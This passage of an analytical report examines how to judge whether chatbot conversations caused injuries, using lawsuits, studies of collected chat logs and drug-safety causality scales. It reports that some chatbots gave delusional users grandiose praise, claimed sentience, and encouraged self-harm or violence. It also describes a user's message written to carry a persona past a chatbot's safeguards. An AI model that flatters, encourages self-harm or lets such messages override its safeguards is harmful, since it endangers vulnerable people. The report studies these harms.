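Above all, a transcript contains only the conversation that took place, so it can't show what the man in London would have done that week with a more cautious chatbot, or with none. He later put the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a health professional. So a better answer was possible, but he might have ignored it, as he was ignoring his doctors.

### Missing, selected and altered messages

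Even a genuine transcript can mislead if part of it is missing, and the person supplying it may not realise that anything is.

| Weakness | How it can mislead | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | They can crop out the question, the date or a warning, and anyone can alter the text on a web page before capturing it | The original account, or a data export |
| Chosen excerpts | Ten alarming replies may come from a conversation that also contained many cautious ones | The whole conversation, or a count of what was left out |
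| Deleted chats | A gap looks like a period in which nothing happened | The company's records, if it still has them |
| Edited or regenerated replies | A user can reword a message or ask for another answer, and the screen then shows only one version | An export that includes the other versions |
| Several chats, accounts or products | Instructions in one chat can explain the replies in another | A list of every device, account and service the person used |
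| Settings and memories | The transcript may not include the custom instructions or saved details that shaped an answer | A copy of the settings, saved at the same time |

Regenerated replies can change the meaning of a whole exchange. If a user rejects four careful answers and keeps a fifth that gives bad advice, the transcript will make the chatbot seem to have given that advice at once. Moore and colleagues describe a user who asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. An excerpt that began just after the pasted message would make the chatbot's behaviour look spontaneous.

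The model may also be unknown. Moore and colleagues had their participants' chat logs but couldn't tell which model nine of the 19 participants had used.

Before using a transcript in an American court, a party has to authenticate it. Under the federal rules of evidence, the party must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the document is what the party says it is. This standard is fairly low. The user can testify that the transcript shows the conversation, an investigator can describe extracting the messages from a phone, or the company can certify a copy from its own records. An examiner can also calculate a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, and calculate it again later to check whether the file has changed. A matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the file since the first calculation, so someone has to calculate the first hash early.

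An authentic screenshot can still be incomplete and leave out the sentence that matters. Under the federal rules of evidence, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require the introduction of any other part that the jury should, in fairness, consider alongside it. This remedy works only if the rest of the conversation still exists.

A hearsay objection is unlikely to keep a chatbot transcript out of an injury case. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The family is offering the chatbot's advice to show what the person read, rather than to prove that the advice was true.

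### Studies of collected chat logs

One person's transcript can't show whether chatbots influence delusional users or merely echo them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta and colleagues tried to separate the two using 390,447 messages from 19 people. Some belonged to the Human Line Project support group, and media contacts referred others. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. It flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

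The researchers then built a statistical model in which every delusional message gives later messages a push towards delusion, and the push fades with each turn. There are four routes: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each of them to its own later messages. Along any route, the fading follows

push remaining after t turns = initial push × e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of fading. The push halves every 0.693 ÷ λ turns. For the users' effect on the chatbots, λ was 1.51, so the push halved in less than half a turn. For the chatbots' effect on the users it was 0.86, or about 0.8 of a turn. The users' initial push was more than four times as strong (5.68 against 1.25), but the chatbots' was the larger of the two after about two turns.

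To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, the researchers removed that influence from their statistical model, which then fit the logs significantly worse. On average, the chatbots' earlier messages raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by roughly 46%, about as much as the user's own earlier messages did.

This is called Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if knowing the first improves predictions of the second made from the second's own past. This is weaker than ordinary causation. Suppose somebody becomes more manic through a sleepless night, and the chatbot's replies reflect the mania slightly before the person's most delusional messages. The replies would help predict those messages even if they had no effect on the person. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this problem and explain that it would be unethical to run the decisive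 experiment, which would deliberately vary what a chatbot says to people at risk of delusions. The labels are also imperfect. When the software flagged a user message as delusional, a majority of three human raters disagreed about a third of the time.

Moore and colleagues apparently analyzed the same logs, which they count as 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They sorted messages into 28 categories. Chatbots credited the user or the user's ideas with grand significance in 37.5% of chatbot messages and represented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. Romance may prolong conversations, or people who intend to talk for a long time may be more likely to turn romantic.

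The most worrying results concern users who expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. Two researchers checked by hand every message that the software had flagged as expressing such thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The paper contains two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence after users expressed violent thoughts, 33.3% and 17%. The 17% may be an error, since it nearly matches the 16.7% of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence.

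Neither paper can show how common any of this is. The participants had come forward because they believed they had been harmed, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. There were also no logs from heavy users who came to no harm. If chatbots attribute grand significance to those users just as often, such flattery does little to explain who becomes ill.

Most of the logs also came without a diagnosis or a medical outcome. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to address this by comparing patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist who worked on the San Francisco case, describes three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of psychosis, as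 frequent showers are a symptom of mania in one of his patients. It could bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it could make an illness start sooner or become more severe in someone predisposed to it.

Dated medical records could help distinguish these possibilities. If the long conversations usually begin after the first symptoms, chatbot use looks more like a symptom. If they begin earlier, the other two become more likely, although early symptoms often go unrecorded. The plan is to study existing patients, so the study may still lack a comparison with heavy users who stayed well.

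### What a plaintiff has to prove

Families have taken many of these questions to court. In American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not.

This standard is less demanding when a claim has several parts. Doubts about the parts compound, as they do for the five links, so a jury that is 60% sure of each of two independent parts should be only 36% sure of both. But juries usually decide each part separately, so the plaintiff can still win. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox. A verdict for the plaintiff is therefore not quite a finding that the whole story is probably true.

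Courts start with the but-for test to decide cause in fact. Juries in California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The conduct must be more than a remote or trivial contribution, and it ordinarily isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

Attribution compares what happened with what would have happened without the conversation. A lawsuit is about something the company did wrong, such as releasing a chatbot without an adequate safeguard, so the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the safeguard had been in place. A family could prove that a conversation contributed to an injury and still lose, because a properly designed chatbot would not have prevented it. It is harder to imagine a family winning without proving that the conversation contributed.

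The Florida pastor who had a pulmonary embolism blames his delay in seeking care on ChatGPT's medical advice, which he alleges was often mixed with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. OpenAI disputes the broader allegations. Even if the transcript contains the advice, he will have to show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without it, which depends on his habits and what else he had been told. He will also have to show that going sooner would probably have prevented the embolism or made it less serious, which depends on when the clot formed. A jury could also find him partly responsible for waiting. In California, that would normally reduce his compensation in proportion to his share of the fault rather than defeat the claim.

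**Foreseeability.** A defendant is generally liable only for the kinds of harm it could reasonably have anticipated, though it need not have foreseen the exact events. It is easy to foresee that somebody might delay treatment after reassuring medical advice, but harder to foresee violence against a third person. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A transcript is important evidence of foreseeability because it shows what the user disclosed and when, but the company may have stored messages that no person read.

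**Suicide as an intervening act.** American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. Exceptions vary by state, but a defendant may be liable if its conduct caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse, or if it had a special duty to protect the person, as a hospital or jail does. Many courts now also ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. The transcript therefore matters to families as evidence of both what the chatbot wrote and the person's state of mind.

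In the first major test, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, had designed and marketed predatory chatbots to minors. The company argued, among other things, that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage. She allowed most of the claims to proceed, including wrongful death and unfair trade practices, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling contains no finding that the chatbot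 contributed to the boy's death.

No such finding followed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records on an app maker's website, dates the dismissal of the settled Character.AI cases to October 2026.

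*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, is still undecided. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT became his confidant and caused his suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they also allege OpenAI had documented the themes of the conversations and could have stopped the conversations but did not. Proving that would help the family show that the harm was foreseeable.

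OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its formal answer in November 2025, it argued that the boy had violated its terms by misusing ChatGPT, that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also objected that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it filed the transcripts under seal.

Both sides could be quoting accurately, because a long conversation can contain more than 100 referrals to help and also a reply that did serious harm. The number of referrals doesn't show which messages he took seriously or what the chatbot wrote right after each referral. To weigh the referrals, a jury would have to read the exchanges in order.

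In a newer case, Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT. Habib says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. The family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that the chatbot led the boy "unprompted" into conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and state that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. A complete transcript could probably establish who started those conversations, which a word count can't, so this is one of the more checkable allegations in the litigation.

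Jurors can't be expected to know whether a conversation can bring on psychosis, or how long a clot takes to form, so expert witnesses have to address both general and specific causation. Before the jury hears their testimony, the judge decides whether their methods are reliable enough. In federal court, an expert must have sufficient facts, use a reliable method, and reach an opinion that follows from applying that method to the facts. California judges also exclude speculative opinions.

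A psychiatrist would normally list the plausible causes of an illness and try to rule each one out. In the London case, those causes would include the drugs and the lost sleep, and Shah and Morrin's conclusion would help the defence. An expert who relied on *The Dynamics of Delusion* would have to address Mehta and colleagues' warning against misreading their findings as causal evidence. A computer scientist might replay the conversation on a version of the chatbot with better safeguards to show what a safer reply would have looked like. That would help with the comparison the law requires, but it couldn't show how the person would have responded.

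General causation may be easier to show in some claims about medicines. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Doctors already know that stopping such drugs can cause seizures. If the allegation is accurate, the schedule should be in the transcript, and pharmacy records or blood levels might show whether she followed it. Her parents would still need to show that she would not have stopped the drug anyway.

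According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The coordinated California cases against OpenAI were still undecided when KQED covered them on 1 December. A San Francisco court had brought twelve cases together in February 2026, and they apply traditional product-liability theories to ChatGPT (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) counts 13 new complaints in two days of October, eight of them from state attorneys general.

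The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A deception claim depends largely on what the company told the public and what it knew, so a state may win without proving that any particular conversation injured anyone. Such a verdict would provide little evidence about whether a chatbot conversation caused an injury.

### Getting hold of the logs

A family can most easily get a transcript from the person's own phone or account. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone after he died. If the phone is locked or the chats are gone, the family may have to ask the company, and an executor's right to a dead person's messages depends on state law and on what that person agreed to. Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. A family can also ask the court to order a company to preserve its records. This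 is worth doing early because the company may not be stable, as *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) shows. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, and a bankruptcy filing pauses most private suits against a company.

Families have complained of being refused access to chat transcripts. Megan Garcia told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages, and that Character Technologies had claimed them as trade secrets. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). It also alleges that OpenAI declined to provide his full chat history, so the estate had to rely on excerpts that the son, whom it describes as delusional,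 had chosen to post online.

A company can have legitimate reasons to be careful about disclosing chat transcripts. The messages may reveal private facts about the user and other people, and the Adams estate was asking for her killer's conversations, not her own. A hidden instruction that shaped the replies may also be commercially sensitive. Judges can address much of this concern with a protective order, which lets lawyers and experts read documents without making them public. Trade secrecy seems a weaker reason to stop a mother from reading what a chatbot wrote to her son, since he had already read it.

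The injured person's privacy is also at risk. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* explains that conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal protection given to conversations with a doctor, therapist or lawyer. It describes a teenager who sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. He later settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against the fourth, and one of his lawyers said the messages had not affected the outcome. A family that sues over one chatbot conversation can expect the other side to ask for all the others, and may want a judge to limit the request to relevant dates and subjects before handing anything over.

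## Drug-safety causality scales applied to a conversation

A causality scale is a standard set of questions for judging how likely it is that a drug caused an adverse event. Drug regulators use these scales to judge huge numbers of cases more consistently, often from short reports. Scoring a chatbot conversation as if it were the drug gives respectable-looking results for the bromism case and the San Francisco case, but all the points come from the illness and its timing rather than from what the chatbot wrote.

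### Three ways to judge a report

A 2008 review found 34 methods for assessing whether a drug caused an adverse reaction and grouped them into expert judgement, step-by-step questionnaires and Bayesian calculation (cited in Mouton, Mehta et al., 2017, *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*).

In the first family, an expert reads the whole report and picks a category. One common set of categories, WHO-UMC, comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. The table follows a summary by NTEP, India's tuberculosis elimination programme.

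| Category | What the report has to show |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, stopping the drug has a plausible effect, and the event is a specific, recognised one. Restarting the drug confirms the link, if that is necessary |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other explanations are unlikely, and stopping the drug has a reasonable effect. Nobody needs to restart it |
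| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. Information about stopping the drug may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | A proper judgement needs more data, or somebody is still examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it |

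Stopping the suspected cause to see whether the problem fades is called dechallenge, and restarting it is rechallenge.

The categories leave a lot to the expert's judgment. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* describes the system as a practical tool that takes account of how well the reporter documented the case. The centre uses the system for single reports. For a series of reports, it uses the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list of things to consider before calling an association causal.

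Some experts also attach percentages to their categories. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, describes a research network in which three specialists rate each case separately and meet if they disagree. "Probable" means they are 50% to 75% sure, "very likely" means 75% to 95%, and "definite" means more than 95%. The network ties "probable" to the standard of proof in American civil cases. WHO-UMC doesn't assign a percentage to "probable", so a lawyer can't assume it means "more likely than not".

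A questionnaire replaces the expert's overall impression with fixed questions, often with fixed points for each answer. A Bayesian calculation starts from an estimated probability and raises or lowers it with each piece of evidence. It requires figures on how often the injury occurs in people with and without the exposure, and LiverTox describes it as too statistical for clinical practice.

### The Naranjo questions

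*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) introduced a ten-item questionnaire that is among the most widely used.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
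| 4. Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it without the drug? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did a test find a toxic level of the drug in the blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse with a larger dose, or better with a smaller one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
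| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The total ranges from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 means "probable", 1 to 4 means "possible", and 0 or less means "doubtful".

LiverTox also gives rules for answering the questions. A "yes" to question 1 requires at least two detailed published reports or an entry in a reliable reference work. Improvement doesn't count for question 3 if it followed a non-specific treatment. A "no" to question 5 requires a systematic search for other causes. Something that only makes a person more susceptible doesn't count as another cause.

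Because the scale adds points, a case can score several without meaningful evidence of causation. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe on Monday and breaks a wrist on an icy pavement on Tuesday. The injury came after the conversation (+2), an X-ray confirmed it (+1), and the ice alone could have caused it (−1). The total is 2, which makes the recipe a "possible" cause of the broken wrist. No sensible rater would use the scale this way, but the example shows how little evidence a "possible" rating requires. *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury* describes a similar problem in liver cases, where the scale can reach "possible" without essential data just because the patient took the suspected drug.

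### How well raters agree

In the 1981 study, two physicians and four pharmacists independently judged 63 suspected reactions picked at random from case reports in five leading medical journals. They first used the conventional definitions of definite, probable, possible and doubtful. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 between pairs of raters, although the paper's table gives a maximum of 0.37. Six weeks later they judged the same cases in a new order, using the questionnaire, and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86. Agreement was still high when they repeated the exercise four months later.

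Naranjo and colleagues point out that raters who agree "could also all be wrong". They had no independent way to find out which drugs had caused a reaction, so they compared the raters with a panel of three experts, who had all co-written the paper. Question 5, on alternative causes, produced the most disagreement.

Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. Mouton and colleagues describe two studies in which raters agreed about as well without the Naranjo scale as with it. Liang, Borgundvaag and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Reproducibility of the Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, took 24 published case reports that gave a Naranjo score, hid the scores, and had four raters rescore the reports. All four matched the published score in only five of the reports. Weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, ranged from 0.12 to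 0.61.

LiverTox summarises a Spanish study in which two reviewers assessed 225 suspected liver injuries. They agreed in 45% of cases (kappa 0.17) when using the Naranjo scale and in 72% (kappa 0.71) when using RUCAM, a questionnaire designed for liver injury.

Mouton and colleagues tested the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo scale, by having four raters judge 48 cases from South African hospitals. The raters agreed less when using the flowchart (kappa 0.27) than when using the less explicit WHO-UMC categories (kappa 0.61). The comparison may have been a little unfair to the flowchart, because the raters had only just learned it and already knew how to judge a case by overall impression. But even its developers reached a kappa of only 0.43 on 37 published case reports, according to *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality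 Assessment*.

The pharmacists and doctors in South Africa disagreed mostly over two of the flowchart's questions. One was how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event, and the other was whether objective evidence supported the drug as the cause. Attributing an injury to a chatbot depends heavily on the same two questions, so competent raters may well score the same conversation differently.

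### The bromism case, scored twice

The scores below are only illustrations. They apply LiverTox's version of the rules to the published facts and don't come from the case reports themselves. The bromism case has two suspected causes to score, the bromide and the conversation.

| Question | Bromide as the suspect | Conversation as the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | +1, many | 0, none that are conclusive |
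| 2. Came afterwards | +2 | +2, if the rater accepts his account |
| 3. Improved on stopping | +1 | 0, he stopped the bromide, and the conversation had ended months before |
| 4. Returned on restarting | 0, nobody tried it | 0, nobody tried it |
| 5. Alternative causes | +2, his doctors found no better explanation | −1 if yes, 0 if unknown, +2 if no |
| 6. Placebo | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Toxic level | +1, 1700 mg/L in his blood | 0, no equivalent test |
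| 8. Dose | 0, not reported | 0, not reported |
| 9. Earlier reaction | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Objective evidence | +1, the blood test | +1, the same blood test |
| **Total** | **8, "probable"** | **2 or 3, "possible", or 5, "probable"** |

A score of 8 for bromide is surprisingly low for a poisoning confirmed by a blood test. LiverTox's rules allow a "yes" to question 4 when the link is well known and restarting the drug would be unethical, which would raise the total to 10, or "definite". Strictly speaking, though, the scale doesn't apply to this case, because Naranjo and colleagues excluded poisoning from their definition of an adverse drug reaction.

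For the conversation, the label depends entirely on question 5, on which the original raters disagreed most. The man's plan to give up chloride might count as a susceptibility, which LiverTox's rules exclude, or as a cause that could have led him to bromide without ChatGPT. He might also have read about bromide elsewhere. Nobody seems to have searched systematically for other sources of the idea, so "don't know" is the most defensible answer, which makes the total 3.

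If his transcript were found and showed ChatGPT recommending bromide as a seasoning, it would establish the second link, that the chatbot said the thing alleged. It would be the most important evidence in the case, but it would add no points, because the score already includes two points for timing and the point for objective evidence concerns his illness. The score would also stay the same if the transcript showed ChatGPT telling him never to eat bromide. A strict rater who had refused to take his word on timing could award two points for the timestamps, but would do so regardless of what ChatGPT had told him.

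Rewriting question 7 to ask whether a record shows the chatbot giving the dangerous advice would help a little, because a transcript containing that advice would then add one point. But a "no" subtracts no points, so the conversation would still rate as a "possible" cause even if the transcript showed that ChatGPT never gave the advice. A sensible rewrite would have to let a "no" override the rest of the score.

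Scoring the suspected causes separately is also a problem. When a patient has taken several drugs, raters using LiverTox's rules treat the one with the highest score as the cause, though they are also told to consider interactions. Bromide scored 8 and the conversation scored 3, so this rule would identify bromide as the cause. But the two are not competing explanations, because if the conversation contributed to the poisoning, it did so by leading the man to take bromide.

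### The San Francisco case, scored leniently and strictly

The main disagreement in the San Francisco case is over the woman's relapse after she went back to ChatGPT. A lenient rater could count the relapse as a positive rechallenge, but a strict rater would object that her medication and sleep had also changed.

| Question | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Came afterwards | +2 | +2 |
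| 3. Improved on stopping | +1, her delusions cleared in hospital | 0, she was also taking antipsychotics and had stopped her stimulant |
| 4. Returned on restarting | +2, she relapsed after going back to ChatGPT | 0, the relapse has several possible explanations |
| 5. Alternative causes | −1 | −1 |
| 6. Placebo | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Toxic level | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Dose | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Earlier reaction | 0 | 0 |
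| 10. Objective evidence | +1, doctors observed the psychosis | +1, doctors observed the psychosis |
| **Total** | **5, "probable"** | **2, "possible"** |

The strict score follows the rules more closely. Under LiverTox's rules, a rechallenge counts only if the problem unequivocally returns when the patient restarts the drug in a similar dose and by the same route. The relapse doesn't meet that test, and she did not even restart the same product, because her account had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

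The strict score is the same as the score for the soup recipe. Pierre and colleagues could quote ChatGPT telling a woman close to psychosis that she was not crazy, but no question on the scale counts this as evidence.

Question 1, which awards a point for conclusive earlier reports, may also become a problem as more cases appear. Pierre and colleagues cite the bromism report as a case of psychosis from sodium bromide taken "at the suggestion of an AI chatbot", although nobody knows what ChatGPT suggested. A later rater might mistake two or three such sentences for conclusive reports and award the point. Uncertain cases could then count as evidence for one another without anyone having seen a transcript.

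### What doesn't carry over

Several Naranjo questions rely on features of drugs that conversations lack, most obviously dose. A longer conversation isn't necessarily a larger dose. People may also talk to a chatbot for longer because they are already becoming ill, which would produce a false relationship between dose and severity.

A chatbot conversation also has no equivalent of a blood test, which can show that a drug reached the patient's body. The transcript shows only that text appeared on the screen.

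A placebo would be hard to design. One candidate is an equally long conversation on a neutral subject. In a case like the San Francisco one, that conversation might help separate the effect of the chatbot's words from that of staying up all night. But the user would notice the difference at once, and no doctor could ethically ask a patient who had just recovered from psychosis to stay up all night for the test.

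These gaps also limit the score. If questions 4 and 6 to 9 all score zero, the highest possible total is 7, so a conversation could never be rated a "definite" cause, however clear the transcript. Ordinary drug cases have many of the same gaps. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time.

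The scale also depends on the product staying the same. Questions 1, 4 and 9 compare one exposure with another, which makes sense if a tablet taken in March is the same as one taken in June. Earlier reports about GPT-4o are weak evidence about GPT-5, and a person who "restarts" a chatbot after three months may be using a different model.

Perhaps the most fundamental difference between a drug and a conversation is that the user helps to shape the exposure. A patient's beliefs don't change what is in a capsule, but ChatGPT's replies to the woman in San Francisco depended partly on the messages in which she pressed it for information about her brother. If she was already becoming ill when she typed them, the illness helped to produce the exposure that might then have made it worse. Asking only whether the exposure came before the symptoms can't account for each affecting the other over time.

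### What does carry over

Timing is one of the quickest ways to rule out a conversation as the cause. Bromism comes from chronic overexposure to bromide, according to Live Science, so if a man developed it the day after he first asked a chatbot about salt, he must have been taking bromide already. Psychosis is harder to date because it often starts gradually. The useful dates are those of the first symptom, the first relevant message and whatever the person did after that message.

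Investigators should also look for alternative causes in chatbot cases, but they shouldn't assume there was only one cause. The liver specialists' rules limit the combined probability of all the suspected drugs in a case to 100%. That works when either one drug or the other damaged the liver, but not when lost sleep, a stimulant and a chatbot may each have been necessary for the same psychosis.

Dechallenge helps when the person keeps going back to the chatbot, as in many psychosis cases. It is useless for a single answer about salt, because ending the conversation doesn't remove the bromide. Even in psychosis cases, the result is often ambiguous. In the London case, hospital staff kept the man away from ChatGPT while he was taking olanzapine and his body was clearing the other drugs, so his recovery is only weak evidence that the chatbot was a cause. Doctors can't delay treatment to get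 a clearer result, but they can record when the patient last used the chatbot and when each treatment began. If relatives had taken the phone away a week before treatment and the delusions had still grown, the chatbot would be a less likely cause of the growth.

The most useful feature to borrow may be an explicit way to withhold judgment. In the bromism case, a rater who insists on evidence of what ChatGPT wrote would have to choose "conditional" or "unassessable". "Conditional" is right while somebody might still recover the conversation from the man's ChatGPT account or from OpenAI, and "unassessable" is right once that is no longer possible. A rater can choose either and still think the conversation probably contributed if what the man reported is accurate, because both categories record that nobody has been able to check his report. The Naranjo scale has no such category. It scores an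 unanswered question as zero and still converts the total into a confident-looking label.

### A Bayesian update

A Bayesian calculation can be a more honest way to account for the missing evidence. For the second link alone, an investigator might estimate a 20% chance that the chatbot gave the dangerous advice, before considering what the patient remembers. The patient then reports that it did. How much this report should change the estimate depends on how much more likely the patient would be to make it if the chatbot had given the advice than if it hadn't.

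Suppose that 40% of patients who had read such advice would report it later, and that 5% of patients who hadn't read it would report it anyway, through source confusion or a search for a cause. The report is then eight times likelier if the chatbot did say it. The update uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × 8

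The prior odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 8 gives odds of 2, which is a probability of 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%.

The investigator has therefore moved from "probably not" to "probably" on the patient's word, but only for one of the five links. If the investigator also thinks there is a 60% chance that everything else holds, including that the injury would not have happened in that form without the advice, the probability of attribution is 0.67 × 0.60, or about 40%.

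The factor of eight is invented, and a real one would vary with the circumstances. After wide publicity about the bromism case, more people might report such advice without having read it. If 20% of people who hadn't read the advice reported it, instead of 5%, the factor would fall to two, and the starting estimate of 20% would rise only to 33%. A second witness doesn't necessarily add another factor of eight. A partner who learned about the advice from the patient adds almost nothing, because the partner would repeat the story whether or not it was true.

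The starting estimate is even harder to get right. It should be higher than the share of re-queries that produce the bad answer, because the person in the case was poisoned, and poisoned people are more likely than others to have received bad advice. Suppose a million people ask about replacing chloride and 1% of them, or 10,000, get an answer recommending bromide as food. If one in 1,000 of those 10,000 eats it, ten are poisoned. If one in a million of the other 990,000 eats it anyway, that adds about one more. About 91% of the poisoned people would then have received the bad answer, compared with 1% of everyone who asked.

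But the man with bromism had already decided to eliminate chloride from his diet. If people like him would take bromide without the bad answer at a rate of one in 10,000, there would be 99 such poisonings instead of one, and the starting estimate would fall to about 9%. After applying the factor of eight for the patient's report, the final probability would be about 99% with the original rate and 45% with this higher one. Nobody has the data to choose between the two rates, so giving a single precise result would be misleading. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the conclusion depends less on how trustworthy the man was than on how often people like him poison themselves without a chatbot's help.

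### Adapting a scale to chatbots

Drug-safety specialists have adapted their methods to other exposures. RUCAM did better than the Naranjo scale in the Spanish liver study, perhaps partly because its questions are specific to liver injury, such as how soon the injury began and which other liver diseases doctors had excluded. Yet LiverTox notes that even this specialised scale is not in common clinical use after almost three decades, partly because many of its items are poorly described and open to interpretation.

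Vaccines are a closer precedent. WHO has a separate method for judging illness after immunisation, and has concluded that new guidance should cover reactions to the stress of being immunised as well as problems with the vaccine itself. A chatbot scale would similarly need to distinguish the effects of what the chatbot wrote from the effects of sleep lost while using it.

*Digital Adverse Events*, one proposal for chatbots, defines such an event as an unintended negative outcome that follows or accompanies the use of a digital system. It would classify each event by the type of problem, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. By design, the label does not imply that the chatbot caused the problem. The framework could make reports easier to compare, but it has no scoring system and no method for deciding whether a conversation contributed.

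The WHO-UMC categories look like a better basis for that decision than the Naranjo points. Adding points lets a blood test make up for a missing transcript, but attribution fails if any of the five links fails. A rater could judge each link separately and rate the case no higher than its weakest link. The bromism case would then be "conditional" or "unassessable" because of the second link, despite the excellent evidence of injury. The San Francisco case would be "possible" because, although its second link is well documented, sleep loss and medication could also explain her psychosis. If a complete transcript showed that the chatbot had never given the alleged advice, the allegation would fail regardless of the other links.

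Such a system would still depend on judgement, particularly for the fifth link, and raters would still disagree. It would be better to record their disagreements than to hide them in an average. The drug-reporting software described in Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Documenting causality assessments* already lets a national centre enter its own assessment next to the original reporter's, using a different method or reaching a different conclusion. For a chatbot injury, the patient's doctor, the company and an independent reviewer could each enter their own assessment.

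### Automating the assessment

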